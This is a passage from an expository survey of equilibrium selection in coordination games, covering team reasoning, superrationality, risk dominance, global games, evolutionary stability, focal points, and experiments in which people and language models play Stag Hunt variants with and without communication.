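The plan for both to defect gives 6, so the plan for both to cooperate is better if ω is above 1/2. A plan for only one of them to cooperate gives 6 − ω, which is never more than 6.

Bacharach used this model to explain why people split in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, where typically 40 to 50% cooperate. In his account, those who see the game as a problem for "us" cooperate, and the rest defect. This fits the data, but without a separate way to tell how each person sees the game, it could fit many other cooperation rates equally well.

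Under this model, a player who is alone in reasoning this way can do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, the pair's average payoff is higher when only one player cooperates (2.5) than when both defect (2). A team reasoner who wants to maximise the average will therefore cooperate even when almost certain that the other will defect, and will probably get 0 while the other gets 5. Bacharach accepts this, since it is the best the pair can do.

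Sugden doesn't accept it. In his version of team reasoning, a player does their part only with assurance that the others identify with the group and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough other countries have ratified it. Public commitments or long experience of people doing their part could provide the assurance. This requirement protects a lone team reasoner, but two players who are willing to do their part can fail to act as a team because neither has the assurance. The payoffs don't provide it, so Sugden's version needs another source of shared expectations.

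In his later writings, Sugden moves further from the idea that players should choose the best equilibrium. He allows any convention that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone, even if a better one exists. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by randomising, so both players choosing Low, which gives each of them 1, would qualify.

None of this shows that a player ought to identify with the group. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should determine whether one ought to act as an individual or as part of a group. Gold and Colman doubt that it can, at least if rationality means pursuing given goals effectively. Judging whether it would be better to join a team requires goals, and those goals already belong to either the individual or the team. They think a moral argument for joining is more promising. A player who rejects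 the moral premise would still be free to reason as an individual.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar recommendation without treating the group as an agent. In essays reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he argued that if reason determines an answer, that answer is the same for everyone, just as 507 divided by 13 is 39 for every schoolchild. Ideal reasoners in the same position will therefore choose alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do the same.

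Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each from their pairing, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the cooperators weren't acting on the idea. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

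How alike the players have to be depends on the game. Suppose a player thinks that, whichever choice she makes, another player will make the same one with probability s. In Hofstadter's game, cooperating is then worth 3s per pairing and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better only if s is above 5/7. Hunting stag in the Stag Hunt requires s above 4/5, while choosing the high option in Hi-Lo requires only that s be above zero. Among Hofstadter's friends, each cooperator made the same choice as only 5 of the other 19 players.

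Most decision theorists would reject that calculation even for a high value of s. Gold and Colman explain that it treats a correlation as a cause. If the other player is going to cooperate anyway, defecting yields a higher payoff, and if the other player is going to defect, cooperating won't prevent it. Hofstadter agreed that a choice can't alter what is already in someone else's sealed envelope, but he argued that a person can't consistently believe both that an argument for defecting is compelling and that equally good reasoners have failed to follow it. Two exact copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs will choose alike.

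But even for exact copies, this shows only that both players will do the same thing. Players who all accept the usual argument for defecting also do the same thing, which is defect. To get cooperation, Hofstadter must also assume that the rational choice is whichever common choice would be best. His critics reject that step because they think a player should compare actions while holding the other player's choice fixed.

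Small doubts about the other players can also keep a group from reaching the best equilibrium. The mathematician Bob Wolf, one of the friends who defected, invented a game in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others will hold back is more than one in ten. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 89% likely to hold back. Hofstadter would hold back and Wolf would press. Hofstadter noticed that a player who wavers slightly has reason to think that everyone else is wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. He called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that cleverer players might succumb to it faster.

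Stuart Armstrong tried to obtain superrational behaviour from agents with a reflective oracle, the device that lets programs predict each other consistently. His agent queries the oracle for the probability that each player takes each action. If some small change in both players' probabilities would make both better off, the agent shifts its own behaviour slightly in that direction. This would make the oracle's answer wrong, so an answer is consistent only if no such change is possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain from a small equal increase in their probabilities of cooperating, so a consistent answer must be an efficient outcome in which at least one of them is certain to cooperate.

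The outcome may also be very one-sided, since such an agent has to cooperate with a program that always defects. Armstrong therefore added a safeguard that makes the agent protect itself if it would otherwise get less than it can guarantee. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, two agents with this safeguard might both cooperate fully, which is Hofstadter's symmetric outcome, but they might also settle on an outcome in which one always cooperates and the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time.

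The method can fail completely in the Stag Hunt. If both agents hunt hare and each slightly raises its probability of hunting stag, an agent that hunts stag will usually do so alone, so they stay with the hare. Small joint increases help only once both probabilities are above 3/8. An agent could raise its own probability to that level anyway, but against a partner who always hunts hare it would then average about 4.4, instead of the 7 it would get from hunting hare. This problem disappears if the agents share a random signal, because they can then switch to the stag on the same occasions. But Armstrong's agents then move towards an arbitrary efficient outcome, so the method doesn't determine which one they reach in a game with several.

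### When several equilibria are efficient

These approaches work best when one outcome is better for everyone than the alternatives, but bargaining problems often have no such outcome. For example, Chicken and the Scheduling Game each have two efficient pure equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better, so neither game has a payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Harsanyi and Selten require the solution to be symmetric, which makes matters worse. In Chicken, this requirement excludes both pure equilibria and leaves the mixed one, in which the players sometimes crash. In the Scheduling Game, it excludes both efficient slots, so the best remaining equilibrium is slot 3, which is inefficient.

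Team reasoning gives no answer in these games if the team wants to maximise the average payoff, because the best outcomes tie. Slots 1 and 2 both average 2, and in Chicken the two pure equilibria and the outcome in which both swerve all average 3. The argument for team reasoning requires a single best combination, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team should do without one. Bacharach suggested that a team's objective might include principles of fairness, like those in Nash's theory of bargaining. Such principles could favour both swerving in Chicken but, like symmetry, they couldn't give a reason to choose between slots 1 and 2.

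Superrational players do better in Chicken. If both dare with the same probability p, each expects 3 − 12p², so both swerve and get 3 each, even though either could gain by daring alone. In the Scheduling Game, they face the limit on symmetric rules described earlier. Two assistants who cared only about their joint payoff would be happy with either of the first two slots, and could still miss the meeting by picking different ones.

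## The view that agents should choose the safest equilibrium

A developer who can't tell what other agents will do may prefer a rule that limits the loss from guessing wrong. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare yields at least 7 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting stag yields either 9 or nothing. Risk dominance, the second criterion in Harsanyi and Selten's theory, measures this kind of safety.

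### Measuring the risk

Harsanyi and Selten compared two equilibria by how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 8 instead of 9, a loss of 1. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 7, a loss of 7. The product of the two players' losses is 1 × 1 = 1 for both-Stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for both-Hare. The equilibrium with the larger product, here both-Hare, is risk dominant. The units of payoff don't matter, because multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten.

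Comparing expected payoffs also shows that Hare is risk dominant. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting stag is worth 9p and hunting hare is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), so hunting stag is better only when p is above the 7/8 threshold mentioned earlier. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) calls the range of beliefs that favour Stag its basin of attraction. Here the basin covers one eighth of all possible beliefs, but it would have to cover more than half for Stag to be risk dominant.

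"Safest" is a loose description, because the risk-dominant equilibrium may not be the one with the best worst case. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) mentions a variant in which a lone stag hunter gets 6.9 instead of 0. Hunting hare still has the better worst case, a payoff of 7. But hunting stag now has the higher expected payoff for anyone who thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the other hunter will hunt stag, so both hunting stag is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

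The measure doesn't settle the bargaining problems. In Chicken, the driver who dares would lose 2 by swerving and the driver who swerves would lose 10 by daring, so both pure equilibria have a product of 20. In the Scheduling Game, slots 1 and 2 each have a product of 3 and slot 3 has a product of 1. The rule therefore excludes slot 3 but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

When a game has many equilibria, we can consider how well each player would do if the others might be aiming for any of them. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for a game used to rate language models. The game had 128 mixed equilibria, and the one selected by the rating procedure was the least risky when players began by treating each equilibrium as equally likely.

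But defenders of risk dominance need a reason to expect players' initial beliefs to fall in the larger basin. A hunter who starts out 95% sure that the other will hunt stag should hunt stag, and further thought will confirm the choice. The argument from ignorance for choosing High in Hi-Lo also lacked a reason for players to start with the beliefs it assumed.

### Whether a promise helps

In 1990 Aumann argued that, with the payoffs above, it doesn't help for the hunters to talk first and agree to hunt stag. Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag, because a hunter who plans to hunt stag then gets 9 instead of 0, and one who plans to hunt hare gets 8 instead of 7. Even a hunter who plans to hunt hare therefore has a reason to promise to hunt stag, so the promise, in Aumann's words, "conveys no information about what the players will do".

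The economist Joseph Farrell replied that the force of Aumann's argument depends on when the speaker decides. If the hunter has already chosen before speaking, the argument is compelling. If the hunter speaks first and then chooses, the argument is less clearly right, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise, getting 9 instead of 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote in 1996 that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would lead the hunters to choose the stag anyway. Charness considers both views consistent, since speakers have a reason to keep their promises if listeners believe them but not if listeners ignore them.

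Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable equilibrium as the solution.

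This goes further than Aumann's argument requires. If promises carry no information, talking doesn't change what the hunters expect of each other, so two hunters who would have hunted the stag without talking should still hunt it. The case for hunting the hare needs an explanation of where the hunters' expectations come from, and economists have developed two.

### How slight doubts about payoffs lead to the hare

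Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave the first account in 1993, when they introduced global games. In these games, the players don't know the payoffs exactly, and each has slightly different private information about them. The method is now a standard tool in economics. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), for example, uses it to model coups, where each person wants to join only if enough others do.

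A small change to the Stag Hunt shows how it works. Let a hare hunter get x if the other also hunts hare and x + 1 if the other hunts stag. Hunting stag still yields 9 if the other hunts stag and 0 otherwise. The original game has x = 7. Hunting stag is now better if p is above x/8. If x is above 8, hunting hare is better whatever the other does, and if x is below 0, hunting stag is. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from a wide range, and each hunter privately sees an estimate of x with an error drawn uniformly from -0.1 to 0.1.

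1. A hunter whose estimate is above 8 hunts hare, whatever the other does.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just under 8 would need to be almost certain that the other will hunt stag. But the other's estimate is about as likely to be above 8 as below it, and if it is above, the other will hunt hare. So this hunter hunts hare too. With errors of this size, the argument covers every estimate above 7.84.
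3. Both hunters can work this out, so 7.84 now plays the part that 8 did. The next round of reasoning lowers the cutoff to about 7.70, and the ninth brings it below 7.
4. The cutoff keeps falling towards 4. A hunter at a cutoff of 4 thinks the other is equally likely to be on either side of it, and even odds are just enough to justify hunting stag when x is 4.

The same reasoning works upwards from 0, where stag is better whatever the other does, and it also stops at 4. So each hunter hunts hare if their estimate is above 4 and stag if it is below. Risk dominance also switches from stag to hare at 4, because a hunter who departs alone loses 8 − x from both-Stag and x from both-Hare. In the original game x is 7, so both hunt hare. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, which gives a reason for the even odds that risk dominance assumed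 without argument.

Common knowledge of rationality alone rules out neither option in the Stag Hunt, but with this uncertainty added, repeatedly eliminating bad strategies leaves a single cutoff. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extends the logic to games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action in it is a best reply whenever that player believes the others will play theirs with probability at least p. In the Stag Hunt, the smallest such p is 1/8 for both-Hare and 7/8 for both-Stag. The paper proves that an equilibrium is the only one selected if its smallest p is below the belief potential, a number that depends on how the players' information is structured.

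The argument requires the hunters to reason through many steps. A hunter with an estimate of 7 has to hunt hare only after nine rounds of "the other will have worked out that I have worked out". More precise estimates require more rounds, because no round can move the cutoff by more than twice the largest error. If the errors were at most 0.01, it would take at least fifty rounds.

A more basic objection is that the result depends on the form of the doubt. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that, if players can entertain a rich enough range of payoffs, then for any rationalizable action, some arbitrarily small change in the players' beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. Suppose Row knows the real payoffs, believes that Column knows them too, and so on for a hundred steps. The chain ends with an imagined hunter who does better with stag whatever happens. That hunter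 hunts stag, so a hunter who expects to meet that one hunts stag as well, and so on back to Row. Row therefore has to hunt stag, even though in practice no one could distinguish Row's beliefs from common knowledge of the payoffs.

So slight doubt favours the safe equilibrium when the players are unsure of a common payoff and their errors are of the kind Carlsson and van Damme assumed, but not in general. These conditions plausibly describe two agents measuring the same thing with imperfect instruments, but they are less plausible for agents who are unsure of each other's motives.

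### How rare mistakes lead to the hare

The second account doesn't require agents to follow long chains of reasoning. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, studied populations whose members adapt to what others have been doing and occasionally make mistakes.

Imagine 100 hunters who each season choose the best reply to what the group did in the last one. Stag is the best reply if more than 87.5% of the group hunted stag, so if everyone hunts stag, they will all continue to do so, and the same is true of hare. Suppose that each hunter occasionally chooses the wrong animal. In a group that hunts stag, 13 mistakes in the same season reduce the share to 87%, and everyone switches to hare. Switching back to stag takes 88 mistakes in the same season.

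If ε is the chance that a given hunter makes a mistake, the chance of 13 mistakes at once is roughly proportional to ε¹³, and the chance of 88 at once to ε⁸⁸. As mistakes become rarer, a return to hunting stag becomes far less likely than a move away from it. In the long run the group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. Theorists call such a state stochastically stable. In Young's version, each player sees only a sample of recent play, but in two-by-two games like this one the risk-dominant equilibrium is again the stochastically stable one.

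The long run may be very long. If each of the 100 hunters makes a mistake 1% of the time, a group that hunts stag will keep doing so for about 30 billion seasons on average, until 13 of them make mistakes in the same season. For most purposes, that group's convention depends on its history. A group of ten who make mistakes 5% of the time will last only about 12 seasons on average, because two simultaneous mistakes are enough.

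The result also depends on how the players adapt. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that players can end up at the efficient equilibrium instead if they imitate whoever did best. Attitudes to risk matter too. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) considers a game in which two players get 4 each if both choose the first option and 3 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first option gets 0 and the other gets 2. In large populations, sufficiently risk-averse agents end up at the safer equilibrium and sufficiently risk-seeking agents at the efficient one. A developer could in principle adjust agents' attitude to risk in training. In standard theory, payoffs already include this attitude, so adjusting it amounts to changing the agents' game.

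### What people do when they can talk

Experiments suggest that people often make the safe choice if they can't communicate. In the game that Russell Cooper and colleagues used in 1992, the safe choice gives 800 points whatever the other player does, while the risky choice gives 1,000 if both players make it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair reached the efficient outcome of 1,000 points each when the players couldn't communicate. When one player could announce an intention first, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 90% did.

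Aumann's argument doesn't apply to that game, because a player who plans to play safe gets 800 whatever the other player does and has no reason to mislead the other player. Clark and colleagues therefore compared it with a game in which a safe player gets 900 if the other takes the risk and 700 if not. Charness later ran experiments in Barcelona with written, one-way messages, including a game with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. The table shows how often both players made the efficient choice.

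| Experiment | Belief needed to take the risk | Reason to mislead? | No talk | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 4/5 | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | 4/5 | No | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, changed payoffs | 7/8 | Yes | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's payoffs × 10 | 7/8 | Yes | 17% | 86% | – |
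| Charness, Clark's changed payoffs | 7/8 | Yes | – | 84% | – |

Clark and colleagues' results support Aumann. When both players announced the risky choice, they both made it 93% of the time in the first game and only 25% of the time in the second. In the second game, talk raised miscoordination from 27% of plays to 47%, because some players believed the announcements and others didn't.

Charness, by contrast, found that 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome with the same payoffs and only one player speaking. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that a written note may be more credible than one on a computer screen, or that people in Barcelona expected more trust from each other. The data don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a motive to mislead isn't enough to make people ignore a promise.

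To test whether the Barcelona players simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness had other people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same kind of note. About 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did. People were willing to break a promise when doing so earned them more whatever the other player did. In the Stag Hunt, a sender who expects the other player to believe the promise gains nothing by breaking it.

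Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders choose their action before writing the note. Only 38% of pairs then reached the efficient outcome, compared with 88% in the same game when the note came first. Two of the six groups settled almost entirely on the risky choice, two on the safe one, and two remained mixed. The order seems to matter because receivers more easily notice a sender's self-serving motive when the sender has already chosen. In theory it shouldn't matter, since the receiver sees the same note either way.

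The level of risk affected players' choices less than whether they could communicate. Charness used three versions of the Stag Hunt, in which taking the risk made sense only if a player believed the other would do the same with a probability of at least 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8, respectively. Without messages, players took the risk 40%, 35% and 29% of the time. With messages, they took it about 90% of the time in all three versions. Among players without messages, 55 to 60% took the risk in the first two rounds, but only 35 to 40% did in the last two. This decline fits the evolutionary account better than one in which people reason their way to the safe choice at the start.

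Promises can also fail to lead to the efficient outcome when players have no reason to lie. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which players who chose the safe option preferred that the other player choose it too. About half of the announcements were for the safe option, and the players settled on it. The safe equilibrium gave each player 900 points and the efficient one 1,000, so perhaps the extra 100 didn't seem worth the risk.

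### Why large groups play safe

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the minimum-effort game, a version of the Stag Hunt for larger groups. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. The payoff was 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium. If everyone chose 7, each got $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each got 70 cents. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

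In groups of 14 to 16, about 31% of players chose 7 in the first round and 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. When the same two people played repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. When the others will choose only 1 or 7, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 if there is more than a 50% chance that they all choose 7. A player with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50% confident in that person, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be more than 95% confident in each of them, even though the reward for coordinating is the same. Fixed pairs have a further advantage, since one player can choose a high effort for a few rounds to persuade the other to do the same.

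### What language models do

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a Stag Hunt. A model that hunted hare always got 3, while one that hunted stag got 10 if all four did and nothing otherwise. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if each of the others is independently more than about 67% likely to do so, a less demanding condition than in most of the experiments with people. Even so, groups of four different models, all released in 2024, never cooperated without communication. When each model could first broadcast a single word, the cooperation rate was 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, communication raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

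Talk had an effect similar to the one Cooper and colleagues found with people, and this game shares the feature that makes promises easy to believe in theirs. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so no model had a reason to mislead them, and the experiment doesn't test Aumann's argument.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up using the same game, found that the effect is fragile. When the models could talk, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The experimenters then let each model see only its two neighbours' messages. All four hunted stag in just 5% of rounds when they were told about this limit, and in every round when they were not.

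El Mir and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to the thought of hidden players rather than to the missing messages. That is probably part of the explanation, but the prompts that didn't mention the limit also didn't give the number of players. Even when every model could see every message, the longer prompt lowered cooperation from 100% to 70%, so some of the effect comes from the wording or the player count.

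They also planted an agent that always promised to hunt stag but hunted hare. This made the stag impossible to catch, so the other models should have switched to hare once they noticed. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually did. Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag, and models of their type averaged 0.45 points a round, when hare would have given them 3. They had no good reason to keep trying for the efficient equilibrium, because the history they could see showed that they couldn't reach it.

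Language models don't reliably choose stag even when it is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. In *NetworkGames* (2025), models with assigned personalities played a Stag Hunt in which two stag hunters got 5 each, two hare hunters got 1 each, and if the players chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got nothing. Stag is payoff dominant in this game, and it is also risk dominant because it has the higher expected payoff for any player who thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to choose it. The models chose stag 52.7% of the time, and those with "feeling" personalities chose it more often than those with "thinking" ones.

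*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) tested people and models on a guessing task in which players learn only how the group as a whole did. Both did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people helped by never changing their guess, which left fewer players to coordinate, but none of the models did this. The task isn't a Stag Hunt, so the result shows that large groups are hard to coordinate but is only weak evidence of how models weigh safety against efficiency.

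*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) put newer models through a closer test. Each of two agents got a case with a hidden danger that only the other could look up. Looking it up cost a fee and meant giving up a small reward, and the team bonus depended on both avoiding the danger. If the agents share the bonus equally and the fee is the standard 0.10, each gets 0.55 when both look and 0.35 when neither does. An agent that looks alone loses 0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. This is a Stag Hunt in which an agent should look only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will look too.

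At a fee of 0.15, looking was no longer worthwhile for an agent that cared only about its own payoff, even if it was certain of its partner. GPT-5.6 Sol still looked 98.9% of the time. It looked 70% of the time at a fee of 0.30, where the team stops gaining from it, and 4.4% of the time at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 also cut back at around 0.30. Both acted more like team reasoners than like players weighing the risk that a partner would let them down. Scoring based on the team's average may have encouraged this.

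Claude Fable 5 was much more cautious, looking 55.6% of the time when looking was free and 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. In a separate test, Malenfant scripted the partner to do its part and told the model its own payoff. Fable 5 then looked in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so made it worse off. So it was willing to accept a loss for the team's benefit when the partner was certain to do its part. Doubt about the partner could explain why it looked less often in the first test, though the tests also differed in other ways.

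## The view that agents should choose the equilibrium that stands out

Payoff dominance and risk dominance both fail to decide between slot 1 and slot 2 in the Scheduling Game because they depend only on the payoffs, which are symmetric between the two slots. But the assistants can usually see other details, such as that slot 1 comes first in the list, or perhaps that the same two people met in that slot last week. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic argument for using such details. An option is a focal point if players converge on it because it stands out to each of them and each expects it to stand out to the others.

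### Schelling's argument

Schelling begins with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because the other is trying to do the same. They need a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. A precedent, an analogy, a symmetry, a position on a map or a private joke could make a place obvious, and Schelling thinks finding it takes imagination as much as logic.

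The meeting place should also be the only one of its kind. Suppose two parachutists have the same map, which shows three houses and one crossroads. The crossroads is the better choice, even if the houses catch the eye more, because two people who each pick a house at random have only a one in three chance of meeting.

The same approach works when the players' interests conflict. In one of Schelling's games, A and B each say "heads" or "tails". If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything. Players who both try for $3 therefore get nothing, and players who both choose at random expect $1.25 each. But people usually say "heads or tails" in that order, which makes heads a little more prominent. B should say heads if A is more than 60% likely to say it. In Schelling's informal sample, most people in both roles said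 heads.

In games like this, the focal point can favour one side for no good reason. If one parachutist knows where the other landed, and the other knows only that the first has this information, the better informed one has to do all the walking. Schelling accepts such results. The players may want a fairer clue, but they have no way to propose one if they can't talk.

### Why negotiators stop at focal points

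Schelling claims, more ambitiously, that focal points also settle negotiations in which people can talk. Two people dividing $100 would each accept many different splits rather than get nothing, and each knows this about the other. So at almost any proposed split, either could hold out for a little more. Schelling concludes that the bargaining can end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat.

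A focal point can produce that expectation. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can plausibly come down to 50% and stop there, but one who comes down to 49% has no obvious place to stop, so the other side will expect further concessions and wait for them. Troops who fall back to a river can likewise expect their enemy to believe they will make a stand there. Each side concedes as far as the focal point because it doesn't expect the other to go beyond it.

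On this account, a party gains bargaining power if the obvious outcome happens to suit it, so much of the skill in negotiating is deciding how to describe the problem. Suppose two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must divide a tax of $25. The obvious split is $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split.

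The evidence for this claim is mostly indirect. Schelling argues by analogy from games without communication, and from how often real settlements fall on round numbers, equal shares and old boundaries. But those outcomes have other explanations. Rivers make defensible borders, and Schelling admits that an equal split may seem plausible "for too many reasons". The analogy is closest when talks run to the last minute and each side has to make a final choice without knowing the other's. As a possible example from the Cold War, the economist Robert Sugden suggested in an interview with the American Economic Association that American inaction over Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet retreat over Cuba may have reflected a tacit agreement that each superpower would give way in the other's sphere of influence.

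### Precedent and convention

The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how conventions can arise without anyone agreeing to them. In his account, a convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do, and all of this is common knowledge.

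One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. It didn't matter who rang back, but if both rang or both waited, they failed. The residents came to expect the original caller to ring back.

Lewis thought precedent was an important source of salience. If two people have solved a problem one way, that solution stands out the next time. Each success makes people more confident that others will repeat the solution, and eventually they may forget how the practice began. But the current situation resembles past ones in countless ways, so a precedent is useful only to people who notice the same resemblances, which Lewis thought people mostly do.

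### How players might find the focal point

Some theorists explain focal points with level-k reasoning, described earlier for Hi-Lo, in which level-0 players don't think about what others will do. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) applies this to a game in which two players win if they choose the same bottle. Suppose one of ten bottles has an odd shape. A quarter of level-0 players think of the bottles as two kinds and are equally likely to choose either kind, while the rest pick any bottle at random. The odd bottle then gets 20% of their choices and each of the others about 9%. A level-1 player who notices the shapes should therefore choose the odd bottle, expecting to match a level-0 partner one time in five. Two such level-1 players will always match, so a slight tendency among level-0 players can produce full agreement at the next level.

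Schelling described a different kind of reasoning, which Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden later named Schelling salience. Players look for a rule of selection that would succeed if everyone used it. In one of Schelling's games, players try to name the same positive whole number. The rule "choose the smallest" gives everyone the same answer, 1. Favourite numbers such as 7 may come to mind first, but "choose your favourite" is a poor rule because people have different favourites. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that such players ask what "we" need, much as team reasoners do, and don't care whether the clue they use is a good reason in itself.

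In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify the salient choice using only payoffs. In his example, a traveller can reach London by either of two railways, which arrive at different stations at the same time, and a friend has to decide which station to go to. Both are indifferent between the stations, but they know that the Midland Railway carries more passengers, which makes its station salient. Gauthier suggests that each should see the choice as one between seeking the salient station and picking a station at random. If meeting is worth 5, the expected payoffs are:

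| | Friend seeks the salient station | Friend picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller seeks the salient station | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Traveller picks at random | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Seeking the salient station is never worse here, and it is better if the other person does it too. But this description leaves out each person's option of deliberately choosing the other station.

Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory also redescribes the options, but players can't choose the description. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) defines a player's frame as the set of attributes the player thinks about. Perception determines the frame, and the player chooses rationally among the options the frame makes available.

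Suppose two players must mark the same object from a set of nine triangles and one circle. A player who notices shapes can pick any object at random, pick a triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both players pick any object, they match with probability 1/10. If both pick a triangle, the probability is 1/9, and if both choose the circle, it is 1. This makes the problem a version of Hi-Lo, and payoff dominance selects the circle.

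Now suppose that each player notices the shapes only with probability v. Someone who doesn't notice them can only pick at random, and will mark the circle one time in ten. A player who does notice them and chooses the circle therefore matches with probability

v + (1 − v)/10.

If everyone who notices the shapes picks a triangle instead, the chance of a match is only v/9 + (1 − v)/10. So the circle is better even if few people notice the shapes. If those who notice pick the circle, two players drawn at random match with probability v² + (1 − v²)/10.

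| Chance of noticing the shapes | A player who notices matches | Two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 14% |
| 50% | 55% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 83% |

Without the difference in shape, they would match 10% of the time.

An option that is unique but easy to miss may be a worse choice than one that is less distinctive but obvious. Suppose everyone notices that two of the ten objects are bright red, but only some notice a faint scratch on one of the others. If everyone picks a red object at random, they match half the time. A player who picks the scratched object matches only those who also notice the scratch, so it is the better choice only if more than half of people notice it.

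The theory has a problem when every object is unique in some way. If all ten objects have different colours, "the blue one" singles out an object as well as "the circle" does. Bacharach therefore adds a principle that rules out choosing one colour over another when each describes exactly one object. The principle still allows choosing the circle because no other shape describes just one object. But if one of the triangles is reddish and everything else is some shade of green, "the reddish one" also stands out. The theory can't predict which grouping people will notice. Daskalova and Vriend (2021), in *Learning frames*, model agents who learn from experience which groupings to use.

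### Whether salience is a reason to act

In *Rationality and Salience*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1989) objects that salience doesn't by itself give a rational agent a reason to act. In her example, a kidnapper holds Sally and Joe in separate cells and tells each to press one of four coloured buttons. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both then hear a radio report about a party at which everything is red, so red stands out and both know it.

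Sally can reason that she should press red if Joe will, but he has a reason to press it only if she will. As in Hi-Lo, each needs the other to have a reason first. Gilbert adds a variant in which someone on the radio says that both of them are terrified of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red still stands out, but now because neither is expected to choose it, so its salience gives them no reason to press it.

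The philosopher Jane Heal argued that people should choose the salient option because doing so is the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable. Gilbert replies that Sally and Joe would do just as well if both pressed blue. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, which is an additional fact about people. She similarly replies to Gauthier that his redescription helps Sally only if Joe adopts it too, and Sally has no more reason to expect that than to expect him to press red.

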